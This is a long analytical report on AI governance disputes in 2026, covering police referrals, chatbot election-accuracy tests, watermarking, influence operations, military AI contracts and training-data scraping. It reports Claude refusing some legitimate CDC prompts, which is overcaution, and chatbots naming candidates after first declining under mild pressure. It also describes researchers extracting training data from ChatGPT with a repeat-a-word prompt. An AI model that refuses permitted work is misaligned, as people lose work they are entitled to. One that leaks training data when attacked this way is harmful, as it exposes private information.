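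This argument is stronger at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose one in a million of its 900 million weekly users is planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag 810 dangerous people and about 90,000 harmless ones. Sending every name to the police would expose novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts to visits from armed officers, and others might stop confiding in anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

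The families' best reply is that they are not asking OpenAI to report every flag. By their account, the company had already identified this user as a danger and banned her. It had already intruded on her privacy by then, and calling the police would have intruded little further while giving them a chance to act. The ban protected OpenAI's service but not the people around her. Whether a call would have prevented the shooting eight months later depends on what the police knew and what they could lawfully have done.

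OpenAI has since moved some way towards the families' position. In August 2025, it wrote that it "may" tell the police about imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April after the shooting, says the company notifies the police when a risk to others is imminent and credible. Reviewers no longer require the user to have named a target, a method and a time. The company also says it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

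OpenAI treats self-harm differently. In 2025, it said it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This distinction is sound because perhaps a million people a week show signs of suicidal intent, so routine referral would overwhelm the police, and a police visit can make a crisis worse. A friend the user has chosen is a better contact, and in April 2026 OpenAI was preparing to let adults name one.

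A narrow duty to report threats against others to the police would address most of the privacy objection. A company would have to report only after a trained person had read the conversation and judged the threat credible, and it would disclose only what the police need. The weak point in OpenAI's current rule is its requirement that a threat be "imminent", because someone can spend months preparing an attack.

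OpenAI's reports on government requests do not include the figures needed to judge whether the new rule works. They count requests from the police to the company, including 10 emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025, with data disclosed in one case, and 28 in the first half of 2026. A useful record of OpenAI's warnings to the police would include how many it sent, how many the police considered credible, and how many led officers to visit someone who had planned nothing.

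## Tests and records of political information and synthetic media

A wrong answer about voting rarely puts anyone in physical danger, but after a certain date the harm can't be undone. Someone who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot misinformed them may be unable to vote in that election, even if they later receive an apology or compensation.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and share information. Article 25 protects the right to vote in genuine elections, which the UN committee that interprets the treaty takes to include forming an opinion free of manipulation. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date threatens the right to vote, and a fake video of a candidate can distort the opinions of people who believe it. Safeguards can also restrict these rights, for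 example when a chatbot refuses to explain how to register to vote or is built to censor political content.

### The test of seven chatbots

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), the American nonprofit that commissioned the test. Researchers at the consultancy Dewey Digital took popular questions about 63 close races for Congress and state governor from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They entered the questions word for word into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

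In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude gave outdated or inaccurate facts in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The other four products did so in about 7% of answers on average, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions.

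The products refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish.

The test's autocomplete questions may produce more errors than ordinary use, because people often give a chatbot more detail than they type into a search engine, such as where they live. IFPG also asked about attacks on candidates, but only on Democrats, so those answers can't show whether the products treat the two parties alike.

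McQue reported the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The companies' replies appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic objected that some safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API, the connection that lets other programs use Claude. IFPG answered that its internal comparison of the API and the website had found similar results. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to Copilot's election answers but gave no figures.

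Anthropic's objection is reasonable for its own website, but other companies build products on the API, and their users need correct deadlines too. NPR also noted that Anthropic, unlike Microsoft, had published a policy for the midterms, yet Claude had the higher error rate.

### Why the error rates differ so much

Forum AI, a firm that evaluates chatbots, reported far worse results in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The table compares Forum AI's findings on elections with IFPG's.

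| Test and questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, all questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

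The 90% figure would also count an accurate answer that relied on a poor source as a failure, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. The two groups used different questions and products, so the figures don't show that chatbots improved between May and October.

A chatbot's usefulness also depends on where people would otherwise have looked. NPR worked with the ratings company NewsGuard to test how AI products handle false stories spread by foreign states. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots mostly disputed the stories and did better than traditional search results, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot may therefore be better than a traditional search for someone checking a rumour about Ukraine. But someone checking a registration deadline could use a state election website, and a chatbot that is wrong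 one time in three is clearly worse than that.

### Requests for voting advice

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. When the reporter said the voter was "in a hurry", or pressed them in one or two more messages, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave the independent a list, and Gemini declined throughout.

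OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists followed the criteria in the prompts, and that such requests were rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests for whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations. That would be at most 25 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The sample also came from September, when elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of US conversations, compared with more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

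It is debatable whether a list of candidates does any harm. Newspapers endorse candidates, and a voter who wants help matching candidates to their own views is exercising the right to seek information. The inconsistency is a bigger problem, because when a model refuses and then answers under mild pressure, users are left unsure whether they are getting neutral information or a recommendation. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so they are less likely to notice a mistake.

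### Referral to official sources

The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that election rules vary between states and even between counties, and change from one election to the next. The obvious safeguard is for AI platforms to send voters to the officials who run the election. In nearly 1,000 answers collected between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the center found that platforms did this less than half the time, even after some improvement.

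Anthropic went further in October and announced that Claude would use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). After the election, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. That describes what Claude showed people and doesn't establish whether they followed the link or voted correctly as a result. IFPG collected answers throughout the campaign, so it could compare Claude's error rate before and after the change if it tested a version of Claude with access to the new data.

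Two experiments suggest that good data helps. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers studied 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. Some used an AI guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and others used whatever source they preferred. The AI group reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party, and a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates. These results are self-reported, and many people who say they will vote don't.

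In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or a traditional digital guide. They found some benefit from the chatbot.

Both teams built their tools on vetted information. Their results support Anthropic's decision to give Claude better data, but they provide little evidence on the more common practice of adding an official link to an answer that may be wrong. To test whether the link helps, a developer could vary its position at random, then ask users a few days later when and where they can vote.

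### How labels, watermarks and provenance data work

Referral helps people who ask a question, but a voter can come across a fake video without asking one. Developers and platforms therefore try to mark the video itself, using three methods.

A visible label is a notice, such as "made with AI", that the creator adds to a video or the platform displays beside it. Anyone can understand it, but a creator who wants to deceive will leave it off, and someone who reposts the video can crop it out.

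A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured group, while watermarked text might contain 140. Ordinary text would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million times. In a 20-word post, the same preference gives 14 favoured words instead of 10, which happens by chance about 6% of the time, too often for reliable detection. Paraphrasing or translation can also destroy the pattern. Image watermarks apply similar principles through tiny changes to the pixels, and heavy editing can weaken them.

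Signed provenance data is a record attached to the file. A camera or editing program logs what it did, calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone alters even one pixel later, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites discard the record when they compress an upload.

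| Mark | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Someone declared that AI was involved | That the content is false, or that unlabelled content is real |
| Watermark | A particular developer's system probably produced or edited the content | Whether the content is misleading, or whether a tool without a watermark made it |
| Signed provenance | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | That the scene was not staged, or that a file without a record is fake |

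A voter cannot tell from any of these marks whether a politician said the words in a video. A campaign may use AI to remove background noise from a real speech, and an unedited recording can mislead if someone posts it with the wrong date. Provenance data also carries a privacy risk, because a recorded name or location could expose someone who filmed police violence.

Even a reliable watermark doesn't protect viewers if the platform ignores it. Auditors can test this by uploading files with known watermarks, downloading them again to see whether the watermarks survived, and checking what an ordinary user sees. Suppose a developer watermarks 100 AI-made videos, and a platform keeps the watermark on 60 but displays a label on only 30. The developer could truthfully report that it had marked all 100, although viewers would see 70 without a label. Some viewers may then trust those 70 more because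 they expect the platform to label fakes.

### AI-made political ads without disclosure

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026), and by 11 October it had found 220. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the 220 did not disclose the use of AI.

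The count includes only ads that the researchers recognised as AI-made. Convincing fakes without a disclosure may escape notice, so the true share of AI ads without one is probably higher than 70%. The ads also differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, but one fabricated a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, where a missing label matters much more.

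Despite state laws, many AI-generated political ads carry no disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of legislation. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes ads that attack rival candidates, some more obviously fake than others. Disclosure could depend less on campaigns' honesty if developers built tools that mark their output, but platforms would still have to display the marks.

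The Wesleyan figures are good evidence that voters often saw AI-made ads without a label. They don't measure how the ads or the missing labels affected voters' opinions. Researchers could study this by showing an ad with a label to some randomly chosen voters and without one to others, then asking what they believe the candidate said. They should also include real ads without labels, in case labelling some ads makes people doubt real ones or trust unlabelled fakes.

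### Bans on influence campaigns

Governments that want to influence foreign voters secretly have no reason to label their AI-generated content, so developers rely on finding and closing their accounts. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two such cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

In the first case, Russian operators ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work appeared designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They recruited local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims drew official denials. In the second case, Iranian operators invented seven journalists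 and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Much of what the centre published was its employees' own research. Closing the accounts therefore removed a convenient writing tool, but the operators could continue without it or switch to another company's model. They had already used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia.

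Exposing the campaigns may have done more good than the bans. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that OpenAI's report gave new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Editors can now check whether they published the material, and the centre's employees can find out who was paying them. OpenAI also shared information with the relevant authorities.

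OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays within one community, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a policy response or calls for violence. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted. The rating may be too high, because it is based partly on the operators' reports to their superior, and the operators had good reason to exaggerate their success.

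Other campaigns seem to have reached few people. OpenAI reported that the main X account of a campaign it had exposed in 2024 had 172 followers in August 2025, although the campaign's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views. In 2026, OpenAI found no evidence that a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Banning a campaign that almost nobody sees cannot change public opinion much. But follower and view counts don't include private contacts, and in another case OpenAI acknowledged that it had too little evidence to judge the operation's covert work.

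As with bans on scammers, the number of campaigns closed doesn't show how many were missed. Researchers could estimate the total by comparing two independent searches. Suppose OpenAI finds 20 campaigns that use ChatGPT, and outside investigators, working from social media posts, find 15, of which 5 are also on OpenAI's list. OpenAI has then caught a third of the campaigns the investigators found. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 60 in total, and it missed about 40.

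The real total would probably be higher than this estimate, because both teams are more likely to miss careful operators. Investigators would also need to establish that a campaign used ChatGPT, which is difficult when its operators use the chatbot mainly to write internal messages to their boss.

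## Investigations of government and military customers

Armies and intelligence services can sign contracts with developers, unlike covert propagandists, who have to hide from them. Developers may find their usage policies harder to enforce with these customers than with any others. Much of the work is secret, and few of a developer's staff may have clearance to know about it. Cloud companies also promise not to read customers' data, which protects hospitals and newspapers as well as armies. The contracts are also valuable. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 agreements worth up to $200 million each between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government can also threaten a supplier with legal powers that no private customer has.

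A state may arrest or kill someone based on an AI system's output. Most of the people at risk never learn that a company's software was involved.

### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

In early 2025, *The Guardian* and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military relied on Microsoft technology during its offensive in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter with an outside firm's help and announced in May that it had found no evidence of harm to people or of a breach of its terms. It disclosed neither the method nor the firm's name, according to the shareholder briefing *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. Microsoft did acknowledge one large gap: it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. ICCR (2025), a coalition of religious and other investors, reproduces this admission in the text of a shareholder proposal.

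On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, published a more specific allegation that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored about 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate, customised area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. That would be about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million residents of Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings reportedly also informed decisions about military targets. The journalists had internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

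Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with technical help from a consulting firm. None of the three opened the ministry's files. They worked from Microsoft's own business data, including documents, emails and staff messages. A cloud company knows how much data each customer stores and in which country. An hour of telephone-quality audio takes up about 29 megabytes, so 200 million hours would take up about 5,800 terabytes. But satellite images could take up the same space, so investigators who can't open the files depend on what employees wrote about them to learn what they contain.

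Covington found evidence for parts of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. The company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud and AI services, including translation, and helps protect Israel from cyberattacks.

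The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft's withdrawal ended its involvement but not the surveillance. A suspension notice is therefore poor evidence that anyone's privacy improved. Microsoft may still have been right to withdraw, because a company's duty to stop contributing to a harm doesn't depend on whether someone else will take its place.

After the inquiry, Microsoft announced five follow-up steps.

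1. It is improving the review it carries out before signing contracts related to national security.
2. It is re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
3. It will periodically review its policies and how it applies them, for example when a project changes or new events intervene.
4. It will give employees more guidance on acceptable use and on when to raise a question.
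5. It has added an anonymous reporting channel for employees' concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology.

The third step is probably the most useful, because a storage contract that looks routine in peacetime can become dangerous when a war begins. The second addresses the risk that an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing but be unable to tell headquarters. The last two rely on employees to notice problems, a weakness that Foley Hoag's 2023 assessment had already identified. None of the five steps offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded. Microsoft also combines Covington's suggestions with its own, so outsiders can't tell whether it left out any of Covington's.

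### Did due diligence fail?

Fifty-nine shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft shares filed a proposal on 1 July 2025, five weeks before the report on the phone calls. They asked Microsoft to report publicly on how well its due diligence prevents, finds and addresses misuse by customers. The lead filer was the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, the Catholic order whose earlier resolution led to the Foley Hoag study. After the suspension, the shareholders' briefing argued that journalists, not Microsoft's own process, had found the misuse.

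Microsoft says that process is continuous and includes assessments of products and sensitive regions, as well as human rights terms in its contracts. Its president, Brad Smith, credited *The Guardian* with revealing information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

That explains why nobody at Microsoft listened to the recordings, but not the outcome of the May review, because the journalists relied partly on internal Microsoft documents. According to their report, some engineers knew that the stored data included raw intelligence. The shareholders are right that a thorough first review should have looked for such evidence. If true, the allegation about the engineers also weakens any claim, under the UN B-Tech Project's criteria, that Microsoft was merely linked to the harm.

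The briefing also questions Covington's independence, because the firm has long worked for Microsoft and Smith was once a partner there. The concern is fair, but a firm that only wanted to please its client would not have contradicted Microsoft's earlier all-clear, as Covington did. A more serious limit is that the inquiry appears to have focused on surveillance, not on whether the recordings led to attacks on civilians.

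According to the briefing, Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, avoided review before a sale by opening Azure accounts through a self-service portal in 2018. Microsoft closed the accounts in 2021. A stricter review of national security contracts would not necessarily catch a private firm that signs up online and then sells to the police.

Microsoft gives one example of screening a military customer's requests. It says that when it gave Israel emergency help with rescuing hostages after 7 October 2023, it approved some requests and refused others. It doesn't describe the requests it refused, so this is evidence that it reviewed requests but not that its decisions were good.

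### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft enforced its terms after a customer had apparently broken them, whereas Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about whether the terms should exist. Most of the facts of that dispute are undisputed and appear in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

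American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic wrote looser rules for them than for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the defence department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either.

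In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department switch suppliers if it disagreed.

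Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts became involved.

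Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. She noted that an under secretary had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

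In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the second designation, which excluded Claude from the department's supply chain. They held that the department acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) also reports. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

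Judge Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the department has it, so the appeal judges' worry makes more sense if it is about how the model itself behaves. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude also refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model of this kind, so unpredictability alone is a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic.

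The government's better argument concerns accountability. The America First Policy Institute argues in a brief supporting the department that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The under secretary also testified that Anthropic had proposed a procedure in which officials would call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, that was a bad idea, since no commander could wait for a company's answer during an attack. A fixed limit that both sides accept in advance is different because it leaves the state free to buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did.

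On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicates a different kind of threat. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits protect anyone.

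### What OpenAI and Google allow

Hours after the ban, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that he said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required "human responsibility for the use of force". The table compares the terms OpenAI has described with those the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic.

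| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Human responsibility for the use of force |
| Intelligence work | Some foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by intelligence agencies unless the contract changes |
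| Company's knowledge of use | No direct view | OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the government |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also rules out domestic law enforcement, "except as permitted by" the applicable law. This wording makes the limits much weaker than they sound, because the contract may also allow a use once it becomes legal. Anthropic objected that the law itself has gaps. OpenAI may have an advantage in monitoring because its engineers may see how the department uses the models, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from telling the public.

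Altman said in March that intelligence agencies were excluded (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Anthropic partly funds the political group Carson co-founded, so he isn't a neutral witness. A former Pentagon official separately warned that a ban on "intentional" surveillance leaves a loophole. An agency could collect Americans' messages while pursuing a foreign target and say it had not intended to.

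The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't show what OpenAI delivered. The Pentagon could have a legitimate reason for the request, since an analyst studying a terrorist group needs answers that a public chatbot would withhold. But trained refusal is the only safeguard that still works in a classified network where the developer can't see the prompts. If OpenAI removed most refusals, limits on the model's use would depend largely on the customer's good faith.

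Outsiders know less about Google's terms. Biddle's outlet, *The Intercept*, had to sue for more than 400 pages of contract papers from the four companies, many heavily redacted. By September 2026 it had received one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks and was still waiting for Google's equivalent contract. Google described its 2025 deal only in general terms. In February of that year, it had dropped a pledge in its published AI principles not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so any later Google contract should contain one.

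OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on surveillance protect only Americans, although human rights belong to everyone. They would not protect a Palestinian whose calls were recorded by a foreign army. Microsoft's terms are better in this respect because they prohibit helping with mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

### Leverage before and after the sale

Microsoft could cut off the Israeli unit because the files were on its own machines. Anthropic couldn't do the same because it delivers a finished model, which the department's contractors run. After delivery, the company can refuse to supply the next version, or go to court over a breach if it ever learns of one. A developer in this position has most of its leverage before it signs, so it needs to settle the limits and decide who will check them by then.

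A developer's refusal has little effect if competitors will accept the work. More than six months after the ban, the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work from Claude to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The delay suggests that a supplier has some bargaining power, but the department used its own power first. Judge Lin accepted evidence that the measures against Anthropic could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and other developers will have noticed. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

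Companies could monitor military customers better without gaining access to military secrets. A contract could let independent inspectors with security clearance sample the customer's prompts and report only whether the customer had kept to the terms. A cloud company could also use information it already has to start a new review whenever a customer enters a war or its storage suddenly grows. None of the companies has reported an independent inspection of this kind for a military customer, so there is no evidence yet that such inspections would work.

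These few cases can't show how often governments misuse AI or which supplier is the most careful. They became public through leaks, a quarrel between powerful people and a lawsuit for documents. Companies may have accepted or turned down other surveillance contracts without the public finding out. Microsoft looks worse than its competitors partly because people inside the company talked to journalists. No one has measured whether the suspension in Israel or Anthropic's refusal reduced surveillance. The Palestinians in the recordings have no obvious way to find out whether the files still exist.

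## Investigations of training data, data workers and data centres

Intercepted phone calls can also become training data. Amnesty International recounts a March 2025 report by *+972 Magazine*, Local Call and *The Guardian* that Israeli security forces were building a language model from Arabic conversations collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Commercial developers take much of their text from the open web, and the people who wrote it or are described in it usually don't know it is being used either.

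Content filters and usage policies come too late for the people harmed in producing generative AI. They do not remove a patient's scan from a dataset, pay the worker who labelled violent text so that the filter could recognise it, or reduce air pollution around data centres.

### Amnesty's case for a ban

Developers collect text and images from the web with scrapers, programs that automatically visit pages and copy their contents. Common Crawl, one of the largest collections of scraped pages, reportedly supplied up to 60% of the training data for systems like ChatGPT. When OpenAI built GPT-3, the collection covered at least 60 million web domains. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on a database of links and captions for at least 2.3 billion images. Some scrapers have collected patients' diagnostic images.

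Amnesty International argues in *Violations in the Shell* that states should prohibit products built this way. Its argument runs as follows.

1. The right to privacy includes control over information about oneself, and information doesn't lose all protection because someone has shared it in public.
2. An interference with privacy is permissible only if a clear law provides for it, it has a legitimate aim, and it is necessary and proportionate. Necessity requires the least restrictive means available.
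3. Developers of most large commercial models scrape personal data in bulk, without the knowledge or consent of the people concerned.
4. Indiscriminate collection on this scale is never proportionate. It is also avoidable, because developers can build smaller, specialised models from narrower data.
5. The scraping is therefore unlawful, and products that depend on it are incompatible with the right to privacy.

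People who publish personal information online haven't necessarily agreed to its use in a commercial product. A woman who describes her miscarriage on a forum for bereaved parents, for example, hasn't agreed to that use. There is good evidence of what developers collected for older models, but companies now disclose so little about their datasets that outsiders can't check the newest ones.

Whether scraping for AI is proportionate is harder to judge. Amnesty compares it with facial recognition, which also needs huge amounts of data taken without consent. But a facial recognition database is built to identify the people in it, whereas a language model mostly uses people's sentences to learn how language works. The comparison is stronger when a model reproduces personal information from its training data. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal sensitive data of this kind by telling it to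 repeat the word "poem" forever.

Small models only partly resolve the question of necessity. Developers can train small models on scraped pages too, and several that Dahir tested could barely write Somali. A hospital may need only a narrow model that reads its own reports, but people who want one assistant for many tasks and languages would be worse off with only small models.

Another problem with the proposed ban is that it covers "standalone" products such as chatbots and image generators but not a word processor with AI features, even if both run on the same model. If the wrong lies in how the developer collected the data, it applies equally to both products. A ban would also restrict access to information for hundreds of millions of users, so Amnesty would need to show that lesser measures, such as fines or an order to clean the data and retrain the model, could not protect privacy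 well enough.

OpenAI's reply, described earlier, covered the sources it leaves out and the requests its models refuse. Amnesty says this reply doesn't change the findings. Meta wrote that it is committed to the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's AI principles but lacked the time to answer each part of the analysis. Neither company explained how it decides whether a particular kind of scraping is proportionate.

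### When European regulators allow scraping

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, takes a less absolute view. Consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), the EDPB accepts that private developers may be able to rely on another ground, legitimate interest, if they meet three conditions.

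1. They have a legitimate interest. It must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. They need the personal data for it. If a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well, they can't rely on this ground.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Developers can add safeguards to reduce the harm on that side of the balance.

A developer that wants a chatbot to write fluent English could plausibly defend scraping encyclopedias and recipe sites that mention some people by name. But it would struggle to justify scraping posts from a support forum for people with HIV, because the chatbot can learn English without those posts and a leak would cause severe harm.

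Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (November 2026), the final general guidance on legitimate interest, the developer has to make and document this assessment before it starts scraping. A regulator can ask for the document. A developer has a weak case if it wrote the document after the scraping or never considered a smaller dataset.

Britain's Information Commission published expectations for developers in October 2026 and announced that the largest developers had committed to improve. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson finds that the British and EU approaches are broadly aligned but differ on documentation and on sensitive data such as health records.

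Critics of the EU's draft guidelines on scraping disagree about whether the rules should be stricter. EPIC, an American privacy group, wants the regulators to go further and argues that violating privacy for money is not innovation. Zyte, which sells scraping services, objects in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that stricter rules would create "accidental monopolies". Zyte has a commercial interest, but its worry is reasonable. Google and Meta already hold enormous collections of text and pictures, so a rule that stops only new scraping would favour them over a university or a start-up.

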